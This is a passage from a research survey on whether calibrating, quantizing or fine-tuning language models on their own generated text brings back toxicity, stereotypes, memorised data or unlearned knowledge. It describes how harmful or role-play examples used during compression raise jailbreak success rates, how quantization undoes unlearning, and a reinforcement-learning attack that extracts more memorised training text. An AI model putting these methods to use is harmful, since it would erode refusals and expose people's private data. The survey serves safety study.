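| As released | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| With offensive words blocked | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| Further trained on the least toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further trained on the most toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Further training on clean text cut the figure for unprompted text by almost three quarters, but most toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. A developer who tested only unprompted text would have overestimated the method's effect. Blocking a list of words had little effect, which suggests that much of what the classifier flagged did not depend on those words.

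More recent models show a similar pattern. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from 2023 and 2024. For Llama 3.1 8B, post-training lowered toxicity probability from 20.3% to 2.6% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 98.8% to 62.8% on toxic ones. For Mistral 7B, the figures fell from 21.7% to 4.7% and from 99.5% to 79.3%. The paper describes these percentages as average scores, but that can't be right because several exceed the maximum scores it reports for the same models. They are more likely the share of prompts that produced toxic text. All the tests used prompts, so the results don't give a rate for unprompted output from either version.

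The rate of toxic or stereotyped text probably depends on whether a developer samples from a bare start token or an empty chat template. Post-training should have the most effect with the chat template.

### What the classifier gets wrong

All of these toxicity figures come from Perspective, which makes systematic errors. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. Perspective gives high scores to harmless mentions of identity, such as "I am a gay man", and to African-American English and slurs that a group has reclaimed. It misses hatred that depends on background knowledge and contains no offensive words. It also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 when the same insult in English scored 0.97. Gehman and colleagues found the dialect problem in unprompted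 text too, where toxicity scores rose slightly with the likelihood that a text was in African-American English.

The scores are also hard to read as probabilities. Gehman and colleagues treated them that way because Jigsaw had calibrated them, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did so on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. If a score $s$ is correct for such a dataset, then in a collection where a share $\pi$ of texts is toxic, the probability becomes

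$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-s)(1-\pi)}.$$

If 1% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has only about an 8% chance of being toxic. This figure is approximate because real texts differ from Jigsaw's dataset, but it shows why false alarms can make up much of the total when few texts are flagged as toxic.

Other faults lower the counts of toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit its documentation did not mention. Most of an 8,000-character calibration text will therefore go unscored unless a developer splits it up. The limit may also have hidden toxic passages late in Alpaca-GPT4's longer responses. Developers have also used Perspective to filter training data, and a model trained on the filtered text can score well on Perspective while retaining toxic content that Perspective missed.

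Comparisons across years are also unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every update. When researchers rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The counts for GPT-2, Gopher and Alpaca-GPT4 may therefore reflect different standards for toxicity. Nobody will be able to repeat them after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published the classifier's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare future classifiers with it.

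### Stereotypes need many samples

Even a perfect toxicity classifier would miss most stereotyping. *Scaling Language Models* gives the example "The woman is a nurse", which matters only if a model links women with certain jobs too often. Finding such a pattern in unprompted text takes a great many samples. If one text in 1,000 mentions a nurse's gender, a dataset of 10,000 texts will contain about ten such nurses. Even if all ten are women, the true share of women among the nurses the model writes about could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model exaggerates the real imbalance in the profession.

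DeepMind's researchers avoided this problem by naming the occupation in a prompt, such as "The nurse was a", and comparing the probabilities of male and female words. They found bias at every model size, with no consistent trend as models grew. But the results changed when they replaced "was" with "is" or chose different gendered words. The method can detect an association in the weights, but it doesn't measure how often that association will appear in text the model writes without a prompt. In the nurse example, a calibration set of 128 texts would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one relevant case.

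## Does calibrating a model on its own text put harmful content back?

A calibration set that a model writes for itself can easily contain toxic text or copied passages. How much this matters depends on what the compression method does with the set, because calibration uses text very differently from training.

### How calibration text affects the weights

Each layer of a language model mostly does multiplication: it multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights and passes the results on. When a developer runs calibration text through the model, every token produces its own inputs at every layer. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced a widely used quantization method that compresses these layers one at a time. For each layer, it searches for compressed weights $V$ that minimise

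$$\lVert WX - VX \rVert^2.$$

Here $W$ holds the layer's original weights, and $X$ the layer's inputs when the model runs on the calibration text. Each entry of $V$ must be one of a few allowed values (16 at 4 bits).

$WX$ is the original layer's output on the calibration text, and the method is designed to make the compressed layer's output match it. The formula doesn't reward predicting the next token, so calibrating a model on an insult doesn't teach it to write the insult, though training it on the same text might.

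The formula also limits how much one text can matter. For a single row of original weights $w$ and compressed weights $v$, the error equals

$$(w-v)\,XX^{\top}(w-v)^{\top}.$$

The calibration text affects the result only through $XX^{\top}$, a table of how strong each input is and which inputs tend to occur together. The table is a sum over all tokens. In a set of 128 equally long texts, one toxic text makes up 0.8% of the tokens, and a copied passage of 256 tokens makes up 0.1%. Tokens with unusually strong inputs count for more than their share, but a single short passage is unlikely to dominate the sum.

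GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error. Suppose a layer has two weights of 0.4 and the allowed values are 0 and 1. Rounding each weight separately gives 0 and 0. If the two inputs are always equal in the calibration text, GPTQ rounds one weight to 0 and adds the lost 0.4 to the other, which becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. When both inputs are 1, the original layer outputs 0.8, and the adjusted layer's output of 1 is closer to that than the 0 from separate rounding. If the two inputs never occur together in the calibration text, GPTQ makes no adjustment and both weights become 0.

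*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) presents a simpler pruning method called Wanda. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input, which measures how strong that input is across the calibration text. Among the weights that feed each output, it removes those with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if weights of 0.5 and 0.8 have input norms of 4 and 1, their scores are 2.0 and 0.8, so Wanda removes the larger weight. If the norms are 1 and 4, the scores are 0.5 and 3.2, so it removes the smaller one.

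With both methods, calibration text influences which parts of the original model survive compression but does not add new content. Toxic calibration text might help preserve how a model already handles toxic text, including its ability to produce it.

For an assistant, though, this existing behaviour includes refusing harmful requests. If the calibration set contains such requests, GPTQ minimises changes to the layer outputs that lead the model to refuse them. Without them, the method doesn't specifically protect those outputs. The formula therefore suggests that a calibration set could be too clean to preserve refusals. Text sampled from a start token alone may have this problem, since it probably contains few requests of any kind.

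The effect of harmful text also depends on what a method uses it for. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a method for restoring safety during compression, in which 75% of the calibration inputs are malicious by default. The compressed model is optimized to match the original's outputs only on the benign inputs, while a separate safety loss is applied to the malicious ones. When the researchers used malicious inputs alone, the harmfulness score fell sharply, but mostly because the model had become incoherent.

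### Self-calibration in practice

Williams and colleagues sample each calibration text from the start token until the model produces an end-of-text token or the text reaches 2,048 tokens. If a text ends early, they generate another and join the two. They then give the set of 128 texts to an existing compression method in place of the usual web text. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) cites earlier findings that larger sets bring diminishing gains.

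Sampling was not completely unprompted for three of the five models. For Gemma, Mistral and Llama, the researchers restricted the first token to a list of common English words, because these models had been trained on several languages and the researchers wanted English text to match their English tests.

They also proposed a temperature schedule, in which the temperature at token $i$ is

$$t_i = t_{\text{initial}} + \frac{i}{n}\,(t_{\text{final}} - t_{\text{initial}})$$

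for the first $n$ tokens and $t_{\text{final}}$ after that. If the temperature falls from 2 to 1 over ten tokens, for example, it is 1.5 at the fifth. The main results don't use the schedule, since the researchers fixed the temperature at 1 to compare models fairly. In a separate search on two models, a constant temperature of 1 came within half a point of the best accuracy. Gemma 2B did slightly better with a high initial temperature and a moderate final one, which resembles the recipe that Carlini and colleagues used to extract training text from GPT-2. A developer who tunes the schedule for accuracy might therefore end up with more copied text in the calibration set.

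The experiments covered five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters and four compression methods. GPTQ and AWQ reduced the weights to 4 bits, while Wanda and SparseGPT removed two of every four weights. Self-calibration matched or beat the other synthetic calibration sets, random tokens and Cosmopedia, in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and method. Cosmopedia is a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a larger model. For Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and OPT 6.7B, self-calibration also matched or beat real text in all but one case.

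Pruning benefited most from calibration on the model's own text. When the researchers pruned Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT, its average accuracy fell from 67.8% to 53.8% with its own text, 50.9% with Cosmopedia and 54.8% with web text. Quantization depended much less on the calibration set. For Phi-2, replacing web text with random tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 points with AWQ and 0.5 with GPTQ, compared with 4.2 with SparseGPT and 3.4 with Wanda. Since 128 texts of random tokens lowered a quantized model's accuracy by less than a point, a few toxic texts among 128 would probably have little effect on its general abilities, though they could affect a pruned model more.

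The tests cover tasks such as science questions, common-sense reasoning and story completion, but not toxicity, stereotyping, refusal or memorised text. The models also appear to be base models, which have little refusal behaviour to lose.

No published study appears to have tested the safety of a model compressed using its own text as calibration data. Such a test would compress one assistant several times with the same method and precision, changing only the calibration set. The sets would be the model's own samples, the same samples with the harmful ones replaced, and web text. Comparing the compressed models with each other would show the effect of the text, and comparing them with the original would show the effect of compression. Existing research covers these two effects separately, and only with text from other sources.

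### Training a compressed model on its own text

*LLM-QAT* (Liu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2023) also compresses a model using text the model wrote, but trains the model on that text. The method, quantization-aware training, adjusts the weights while simulating rounding, so that the model can adapt to lower precision.

To make the training set, they pick a random first token and let Meta's LLaMA-7B continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The model outputs its most likely token for the first three to five steps and samples normally after that. They need only about 100,000 texts, which is far less data than ordinary training uses but can be almost 400 times as many tokens as a calibration set. If LLaMA copied its training data at the rates Oh and colleagues measured for OPT, about 100 to 200 of these texts would contain a copied passage in their first 256 tokens alone.

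The compressed model doesn't simply learn to repeat these texts. At each position, the training minimises

$$-\sum_c p^{T}_c \log p^{S}_c,$$

where $p^{T}_c$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $c$ and $p^{S}_c$ is the probability that the compressed model gives to it. The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the original model gives an insult a 30% chance of coming next. The compressed model does best by also giving it 30%, even if the sampled text contains the insult at that point. The generated text thus determines where the training compares the two models, and the original model supplies the target.

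Liu and colleagues also tried the more common approach of using the sampled tokens as targets. Average accuracy on common-sense tasks was 62.4%, compared with 63.1% when they used the original model's probabilities. They think the sampled tokens are a noisier target because sampling is partly random. This noise could also affect safety, since a single toxic sample would push the compressed model towards that text.

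The model's own text worked better than real text. LLaMA-7B scored 66.2% before compression. Once compressed, it scored 63.1% after training on its own text, 61.5% after training on web text, and about 58% after training on Wikipedia text. Liu and colleagues conclude that generated text better preserves the original model's output distribution. That distribution includes toxic and stereotyped output, so a compressed model that preserved it perfectly would be exactly as toxic as the original. The paper's main tests measured accuracy and perplexity, so they don't show how closely the method preserves harmful output.

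### The effect of ten harmful examples

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that text used in compression can damage safety. The researchers compressed two assistants, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Before compression, the rate was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma.

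Three of the compression methods, AQLM, QLoRA and LLM-QAT, used a set of example conversations. AQLM quantizes a model and then fine-tunes it, or trains it briefly on new examples. QLoRA trains a small set of additional weights for a quantized model. The researchers ran LLM-QAT on external examples instead of the model's own text. For each method, they compared ten benign conversations with ten harmful ones. Directly harmful examples pair a harmful request with an answer that complies. Indirectly harmful ones contain no toxic instructions but encourage the model to obey, often through role play. The table gives the attack success rates at 4 bits.

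| Model and method | Benign examples | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Llama, LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Llama, QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Gemma, AQLM | 25.3% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemma, LLM-QAT | 20.7% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemma, QLoRA | 39.4% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

Ten examples were enough to change the attack success rate substantially. For Llama with AQLM, compression with benign examples raised the rate by about 18 points, and replacing them with directly harmful ones added another 59. Indirectly harmful examples, which a toxicity classifier might well not flag, raised the rate at least as much as directly harmful ones in four of the six rows.

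Calibration alone would probably not have the same effect, because all three methods include fine-tuning. With AQLM at 8 bits, Llama's attack success rate was 17.1% with benign examples and 75.3% with directly harmful ones, almost the same as at 4 bits. If a loss of precision were the main cause, 8-bit compression should have done much less damage. Fine-tuning on harmful examples seems a more likely explanation, and GPTQ and Wanda do not include fine-tuning.

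The harmful calibration sets also contained only harmful examples, whereas a set the model generated itself would be mostly ordinary text. Chen and colleagues took the examples from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and also used AdvBench to test the models, so the similarity between the examples and the test questions may have inflated the results. The figures here come from the paper's results table, and some differ from those in its discussion. For Llama with AQLM and indirectly harmful examples, for instance, the figure is 75.5% in the table and 73.5% in the discussion.

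Chen and colleagues propose a repair method that uses text from the original model. They give the same prompts to the original and compressed models, then train the compressed model to prefer the original's answers to its own, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. With benign prompts, this lowered the attack success rate of 4-bit Llama to 1.8%. Text from the original model can therefore restore refusals in a compressed model, as well as abusive content. However, the method relies on external prompts and preference training, so it is quite different from calibrating on unprompted text.

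### Refusals can weaken without any harmful text

Compression can make a model less safe even without harmful text in the process. Chen and colleagues class AWQ as a method that doesn't need calibration data, so they tested it without any, though Williams and colleagues list it among the methods that do use such data. Chen and colleagues tried to draw out harmful answers from Llama using six different sampling settings. The attack success rate was 18% to 30% before compression and 30% to 42% after 4-bit AWQ, and it rose at every setting. These rates are not comparable with the 0.3% above, which comes from a different test.

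*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether ordinary quality scores would reveal such a loss. The study covered six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, including 11 versions compressed to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. In seven of the 11, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality score improved or dropped by less than two points. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, whose quality score rose by 8 points while its refusals fell by 68.

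Low precision doesn't fully explain these losses. Kadadekar also tested models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. Even in the 2-bit GGUF versions, the largest change in refusals, as judged by another language model, was 16 points. With 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, the largest changes were 57 and 51 points. The difference could come from the algorithms, the calibration text or which parts of a model each method keeps at higher precision. Kadadekar did not vary the calibration text, so the study can't distinguish these explanations.

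Good results on capability tests are therefore weak evidence that a self-calibrated model is safe. After calibration on its own text, a model can keep its accuracy but refuse far fewer harmful requests, and the calibration text may not be the cause.

### Stereotypes after compression

Compression can also bring out stereotypes that post-training had suppressed. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave three assistants 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. They used only questions whose context doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is always "unknown". For example, a question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which is bad with computers. The researchers asked each question five times at each of five precision levels.

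They then took the questions for which a model had never chosen the stereotyped answer at full precision, and counted how many it answered that way at least once after compression.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

The stereotyped answers were too consistent to be mainly due to chance, though chance could explain a single one in five tries. At 3 bits, 15.5% of Mistral's answers to questions it had answered without stereotypes at full precision were stereotyped. These came from only 17.7% of the questions, so on average the model gave the stereotyped answer in nearly nine of ten attempts at an affected question. The same calculation gives over 90% for the other two models.

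Compression also made some reliably stereotyped answers less so, but far more questions became biased than unbiased. The overall share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% at 3 bits, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Rath and Maliakkal think the models lost some of the restraint learned in instruction tuning and relied more on associations from earlier training. If so, the stereotypes were already in the weights, as the defence of self-generated text implies, but compression made them more likely to appear in answers.

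The calibration text is an unlikely cause here because Rath and Maliakkal compressed the models with Apple's MLX software and describe no calibration set. They did not test GPTQ or AWQ, which might give different results.

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared versions of Qwen3.6-27B that ranged from 16 bits per weight to about one. The compressed versions still refused 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions from BBQ. But when the questions were open-ended, in eight languages, an independent language model judged that about one answer in four contained a stereotype.

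It is unclear whether compression caused the stereotyping. The independent judge's rate was nearly flat, with stereotypes in 23.8% of answers from the 4-bit version, 26.7% from a more compressed version and 26.6% from the one-bit version. A smaller judge from the Qwen family found much lower rates, but they rose steadily with compression, from 4.2% to 5.3% to 7.8%. The independent scores begin with the 4-bit version, so they don't show how often the uncompressed model stereotyped. On a separate test of biased continuations, both judges found an increase between the 4-bit and 2-bit versions, from 13.5% to 23.0% according to the independent one. Ferrara regards the high level of stereotyping as well established and its growth with compression as provisional.

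The stable BBQ results seem to conflict with those of Rath and Maliakkal. Ferrara's model was four to seven times as large, which may have made it more robust. Compressed models also often keep some parts at higher precision than their labels suggest. Ferrara measured the nominally 4-bit version at 5.2 bits per weight and the 2-bit version at 2.8. Ferrara raises the possibility that the model had seen similar questions in training and learned how to answer them.

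Ferrara explains the difference between refusals and open-ended answers with a simple model of rounding errors. A model avoids a stereotype when its internal score for doing so exceeds the score for the alternative by some margin $m$. Compression disturbs this margin by a random amount with a typical size of $\sigma$, and the chance that the disturbance reverses the choice is

$$\Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

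where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each bit removed doubles $\sigma$. If the margin starts at three times $\sigma$, the chance of a reversal is 0.1%. It rises to 7% after the loss of one bit and 23% after the loss of two. A behaviour with a margin of 20 times $\sigma$ would survive all of this. Ferrara suggests that post-training gives refusals wide margins because it rewards them directly, while avoiding stereotypes in open-ended writing gets only narrow ones. But the large losses of refusals in Kadadekar's smaller models suggest that refusals don't always have wide margins.

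Compression methods run calibration text through a model to decide which weights to protect. Ferrara thinks this text does not lead them to protect the weights that prevent stereotyping, because it covers coding and general conversation. Ferrara did not test this explanation by changing the text. If the explanation is right, a model's own unprompted text is unlikely to help much, because it rarely contains relevant cases.

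### Knowledge that a developer tried to remove

The return of "unlearned" knowledge is the strongest evidence that compression can bring back content a model had stopped producing. Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as a private record or a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied several unlearning methods and then quantized the resulting models. With methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantization to 8 bits changed little.

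In one test, the researchers tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from a model trained on them. They gave the model the beginnings of passages and scored how closely its continuations matched the real text. The score was 99.8 before unlearning and 13.0 afterward, close to the 14.3 of a model that had not trained on the novels. When they quantized the unlearned model to 4 bits, the score rose to 75.6.

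Rounding explains most of this. Quantization to $N$ bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step size

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 8. At 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 7.8, so most of the change remains. Unlearning methods deliberately keep changes small because large ones would damage the rest of the model.

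The changes can be much smaller than in this example. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports changes of around $10^{-6}$ per weight for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with a 4-bit step of about $8.4\times10^{-4}$. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, only about one in 840 would round to a different value. The quantized model would then be almost identical to one that never went through unlearning.

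Calibration text made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues compared plain rounding, which uses no text, with AWQ and GPTQ, which they calibrated on general text. In a test with news articles, one unlearning method had lowered the score for verbatim recall from 58.4 to 14.1. Quantization raised it to 33.8 with plain rounding, 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ. The original model scored 34.2 when quantized without any unlearning, so as far as this test could measure, quantization had undone the unlearning completely.

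This is a problem for the defence of self-calibration, although the model's own text does no harm here. Suppose a developer uses unlearning to remove someone's address, and the unlearned model then writes its own calibration set. The address will almost certainly not appear in any of the 128 texts, so a developer who reads them all will find nothing wrong. The compressed model may still reveal the address to anyone who asks. Williams and colleagues are right that such content must already be in the weights, but compression can still create a new safety issue by making it accessible again.

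Later research has confirmed the problem and made some progress on it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that unlearned models retained about 13% of the targeted knowledge from news articles at full precision and 54% at 4 bits. The obvious remedy is to change the weights more, which Zhang and colleagues tried by taking bigger training steps on only the most relevant parts of the model. In one test on the novels, this cut the score for knowledge of the books after quantization from 33.7 to 4.8, but the model's score on general factual questions fell from an already low 6.0 to zero.

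In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) instead require the unlearned model's output scores on the targeted examples to differ from the original's by at least half a quantization step, and they report that the forgetting survives 4-bit compression. *KUDA* (2026), which presents another unlearning method, found no consistent recovery of knowledge at 4 or 8 bits, though 4-bit compression made the model somewhat less capable generally. A developer who has removed something from a model therefore needs to test for it again after compression by asking the model about it directly.

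## Does training a model on its own text make stored content easier to draw out?

Unlike calibration, fine-tuning makes the training text itself more probable. Yet even if a model's own samples include copied passages or abuse, fine-tuning on them does not, on average, make the model produce more of either, provided the samples are an unaltered cross-section of what it writes. Developers rarely meet that condition exactly, and the effect depends largely on how their samples differ from such a cross-section.

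### Why unaltered samples cancel out

Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a text $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make $x$ more probable, and each training step moves the weights a short way along it. When the model writes the training texts itself, the average gradient is

$$\begin{aligned}
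\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right] &= \sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)} \\
&= \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) \\
&= \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The last line uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, whatever the weights are.

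Suppose a model can write only an insult, which it does 1% of the time, or a greeting, which it does 99% of the time. A single weight, the logarithm of the odds of an insult, controls the balance. When the model is trained on its own text, each insult raises this weight by 0.99 units and each greeting lowers it by 0.01. There are 99 greetings for every insult, so the total change is zero.

The result also holds beyond the first step. With unlimited samples from the original model, the training loss is lowest when the trained model's probabilities equal the original's. The original weights already achieve this, so training cannot lower the loss further.

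This is a stronger argument for self-generated text than pointing out that the model already encoded the content, because it covers how easily the content can be drawn out as well as whether it is stored. But it assumes very many samples, a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, no prompt, and no selection among the results.

### What upsets the balance

Real datasets are finite, so by chance some content appears more or less often than its probability predicts. If a passage has a probability of one in 100,000 and a developer generates 100,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that the passage never appears, a 37% chance that it appears once and a 26% chance that it appears more than once. Training on those texts lowers the passage's probability if it never appears and raises it if it appears more than once.

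Training a model on its own text affects private details very unevenly. In the earlier example of 1,000 people whose details each had a one in ten million chance of appearing, a million samples would contain the details of about 95 people. Each of those people's details would appear in at least one of the million texts, which is ten times the model's original rate. Training that fitted this dataset perfectly would make their details about ten times as likely to appear and almost eliminate the chance of anyone else's appearing. The average over all 1,000 people would stay the same. Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, but repeated passes over the same texts bring it closer.

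Sampling temperature has a more systematic effect. Suppose a model has memorised a 50-token passage and, given its opening, assigns 90% to the correct token at each step and 10% to a single alternative. At a temperature of 1, its chance of producing the whole passage is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. At 0.7, the correct token's share rises to about 96% and the chance of producing the passage to about 12%. At 1.25, the figures fall to about 85% and 0.035%. Training on the samples moves the model's ordinary output towards these altered probabilities, so low-temperature samples should strengthen such a passage and high-temperature samples should weaken it.

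A prompt can change the mix of content far more. If emails make up 0.1% of a model's unprompted text, and a developer prompts it for emails and trains on the results, the share of emails in the training data is a thousand times higher than in the unprompted text. If the developer instead trains the model only to produce each answer given its prompt, the gradients cancel for each prompt separately, as long as the temperature is 1. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) trains models this way on one unchecked answer to each programming problem. The method can still improve a model because it generates the answers at a chosen temperature and can exclude unlikely tokens.

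Developers also discard some samples and keep others. If $w(x)$ is the relative chance of keeping a text, training moves the model towards

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,w(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,w(x).$$

Suppose 0.2% of a model's samples contain a certain kind of content. If selection favours these samples fourfold, their share of the training data rises to

$$\frac{0.002 \times 4}{0.002 \times 4 + 0.998} \approx 0.8\%.$$

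If a filter instead removes 90% of these cases, their share falls from 0.2% to about 0.02%, or from 2,000 to about 200 in a million texts. Gehman and colleagues similarly raised and lowered GPT-2's toxicity by selecting web text for training.

The average push under selection is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p}\!\left(w(x),\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right),$$

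where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. Discarding samples at random therefore produces no push on average. But a filter can favour stored content without anyone intending it. One that rewards good spelling and natural phrasing might keep more copied passages, because a person wrote them and perhaps an editor corrected them.

The formula describes the target that training moves towards, but a real model may not reach it. A model also generalises, so training on one email address can change the probability of another that never appears in the data. Only experiments can show how large these effects are.

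### Training on unprompted text

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They generated about five million tokens from base models, prompting with only the start token, and trained the same models on this text for 40 passes. They did not filter the text for quality, but they removed text that overlapped with their test questions.

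Memorisation was measured by giving two Pythia models the first 50 tokens of 40,000 passages from their original training data and counting how many passages each model continued word for word, before and after self-training. The table shows the approximate results at the higher of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights).

| Model and material | Before | After | Change |
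|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, ordinary text | 184 | near zero | −97% |
| Pythia 6.9B, ordinary text | 540 | 34 | −94% |
| Pythia 1B, code | 1,900 | 950 | −50% |
| Pythia 6.9B, code | 2,660 | 1,390 | −48% |

Self-training made memorised passages much harder to extract. The models also assigned lower probabilities to the true continuations, so the decline was not just a matter of the correct token slipping from first to second place somewhere in a passage. The abstract's claim of a drop of over 95% holds only for ordinary text in the smaller model. At a learning rate ten times lower, memorisation fell moderately in the smaller model and hardly changed in the larger one.

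These results don't confirm the zero-gradient argument, because the researchers sampled the text for the Pythia tests at a temperature of 1.25. In the example above, that temperature cut the probability of a memorised passage to about a fifteenth. It can also make text incoherent. When Alemohammad and colleagues used a small Qwen model to score text it had generated at this temperature, the typical token had a probability of about one in 9,000, which suggests that much of that text was incoherent. Ordinary forgetting may also have contributed to the Pythia results, because further training on almost anything can overwrite some memorised text. The main Pythia results don't include a model trained on other text for comparison.

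Alemohammad and colleagues instead think that self-training strengthens the model's existing general abilities while weakening its recall of specific passages. They point out that Pythia 6.9B improved by about 2.5 points on a science test and 1.5 points on a test of everyday reasoning while its memorisation collapsed. At the same learning rate, the smaller model's test scores rose and then fell, but its memorisation fell throughout.

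A Qwen model with half a billion parameters became better at mathematics, reasoning and programming after training on its own unprompted text, although some of the mathematical gains faded as training continued. Training on the same amount of public web text and other documents did not have this effect. No outside information entered the model during self-training, so the process must have made existing abilities more accessible, which makes the result relevant to harmful content the model already encodes. The effect depended on the model. A small LLaMA model improved only on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and comprehension, and it became worse at programming.

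The Qwen gains also did not depend on the generated text resembling the test. Alemohammad and colleagues split the text by how close it was in meaning to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The less similar half improved the model's score about as much as the more similar half. If harmful abilities behave the same way, self-training might strengthen them even after harmful samples are removed. But the researchers tested only useful abilities, and a habit such as insulting people may not behave like skill in mathematics.

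### Rewarding text that looks human-written

Oh and colleagues measured how much training data the OPT models revealed without a prompt, then tried to increase that amount. They estimated which of the models' samples looked most like human writing and used reinforcement learning to reward the models for producing more text like them. They expected this reward to favour passages copied from the training data, because those passages were written by humans.

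Training on their own text made stored content easier to extract from all six models. The table shows how many samples per 100,000 contained at least 50 tokens of verbatim training data, before and after this training. The last column counts each extracted passage only once.

| Model | Before | After | Increase | Increase without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 101 | 169 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
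| OPT-350M | 207 | 325 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| OPT-1.3B | 97 | 775 | 8.0 times | 8.4 times |
| OPT-2.7B | 127 | 517 | 4.1 times | 4.4 times |
| OPT-6.7B | 145 | 545 | 3.8 times | 3.7 times |
| OPT-13B | 193 | 786 | 4.1 times | 2.6 times |

For OPT-1.3B, the expected number of matches in a standard calibration set would rise from one to about eight. The copied stretches also became longer. Before training, only one of this model's 100,000 samples contained a match of 192 tokens or more, compared with 145 afterwards. (The paper also reports a longest match of 1,163 words, which can't be right for samples of 256 tokens.)

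After the training, the models revealed passages they had not revealed before. For the four models with over a billion parameters, between 70% and 98% of the samples with matches shared fewer than 64 tokens with anything extracted earlier. The models' overall output also became slightly more varied. So the training made a different and larger part of the stored text accessible without showing the models any new documents.

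The size of the effect is more striking because the reward was imprecise. In tests by Oh and colleagues, the program that assigned the rewards picked the more human-looking text of a pair only 63% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reinforcement learning applies this preference many times, so it can have a much larger effect than a single round of filtering.

This experiment was an attack, so it does not measure the effects of ordinary self-training. It shows that selection can make stored text more accessible even if the selection criterion does not explicitly involve memorisation. A developer who wants natural-sounding synthetic data might use a similar criterion for innocent reasons. However, the researchers did not test ordinary quality filters or count how many of the revealed passages were private or harmful, and they studied only one family of models.

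### Email addresses after training on generated emails

In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Aghdam and colleagues (2024) tested whether synthetic data exposes personal information when no attacker chooses the text. They used emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pythia models' training data. They had Pythia 12B continue the openings of real Enron emails and fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the results. Then they gave each model a person's name and asked for that person's email address.

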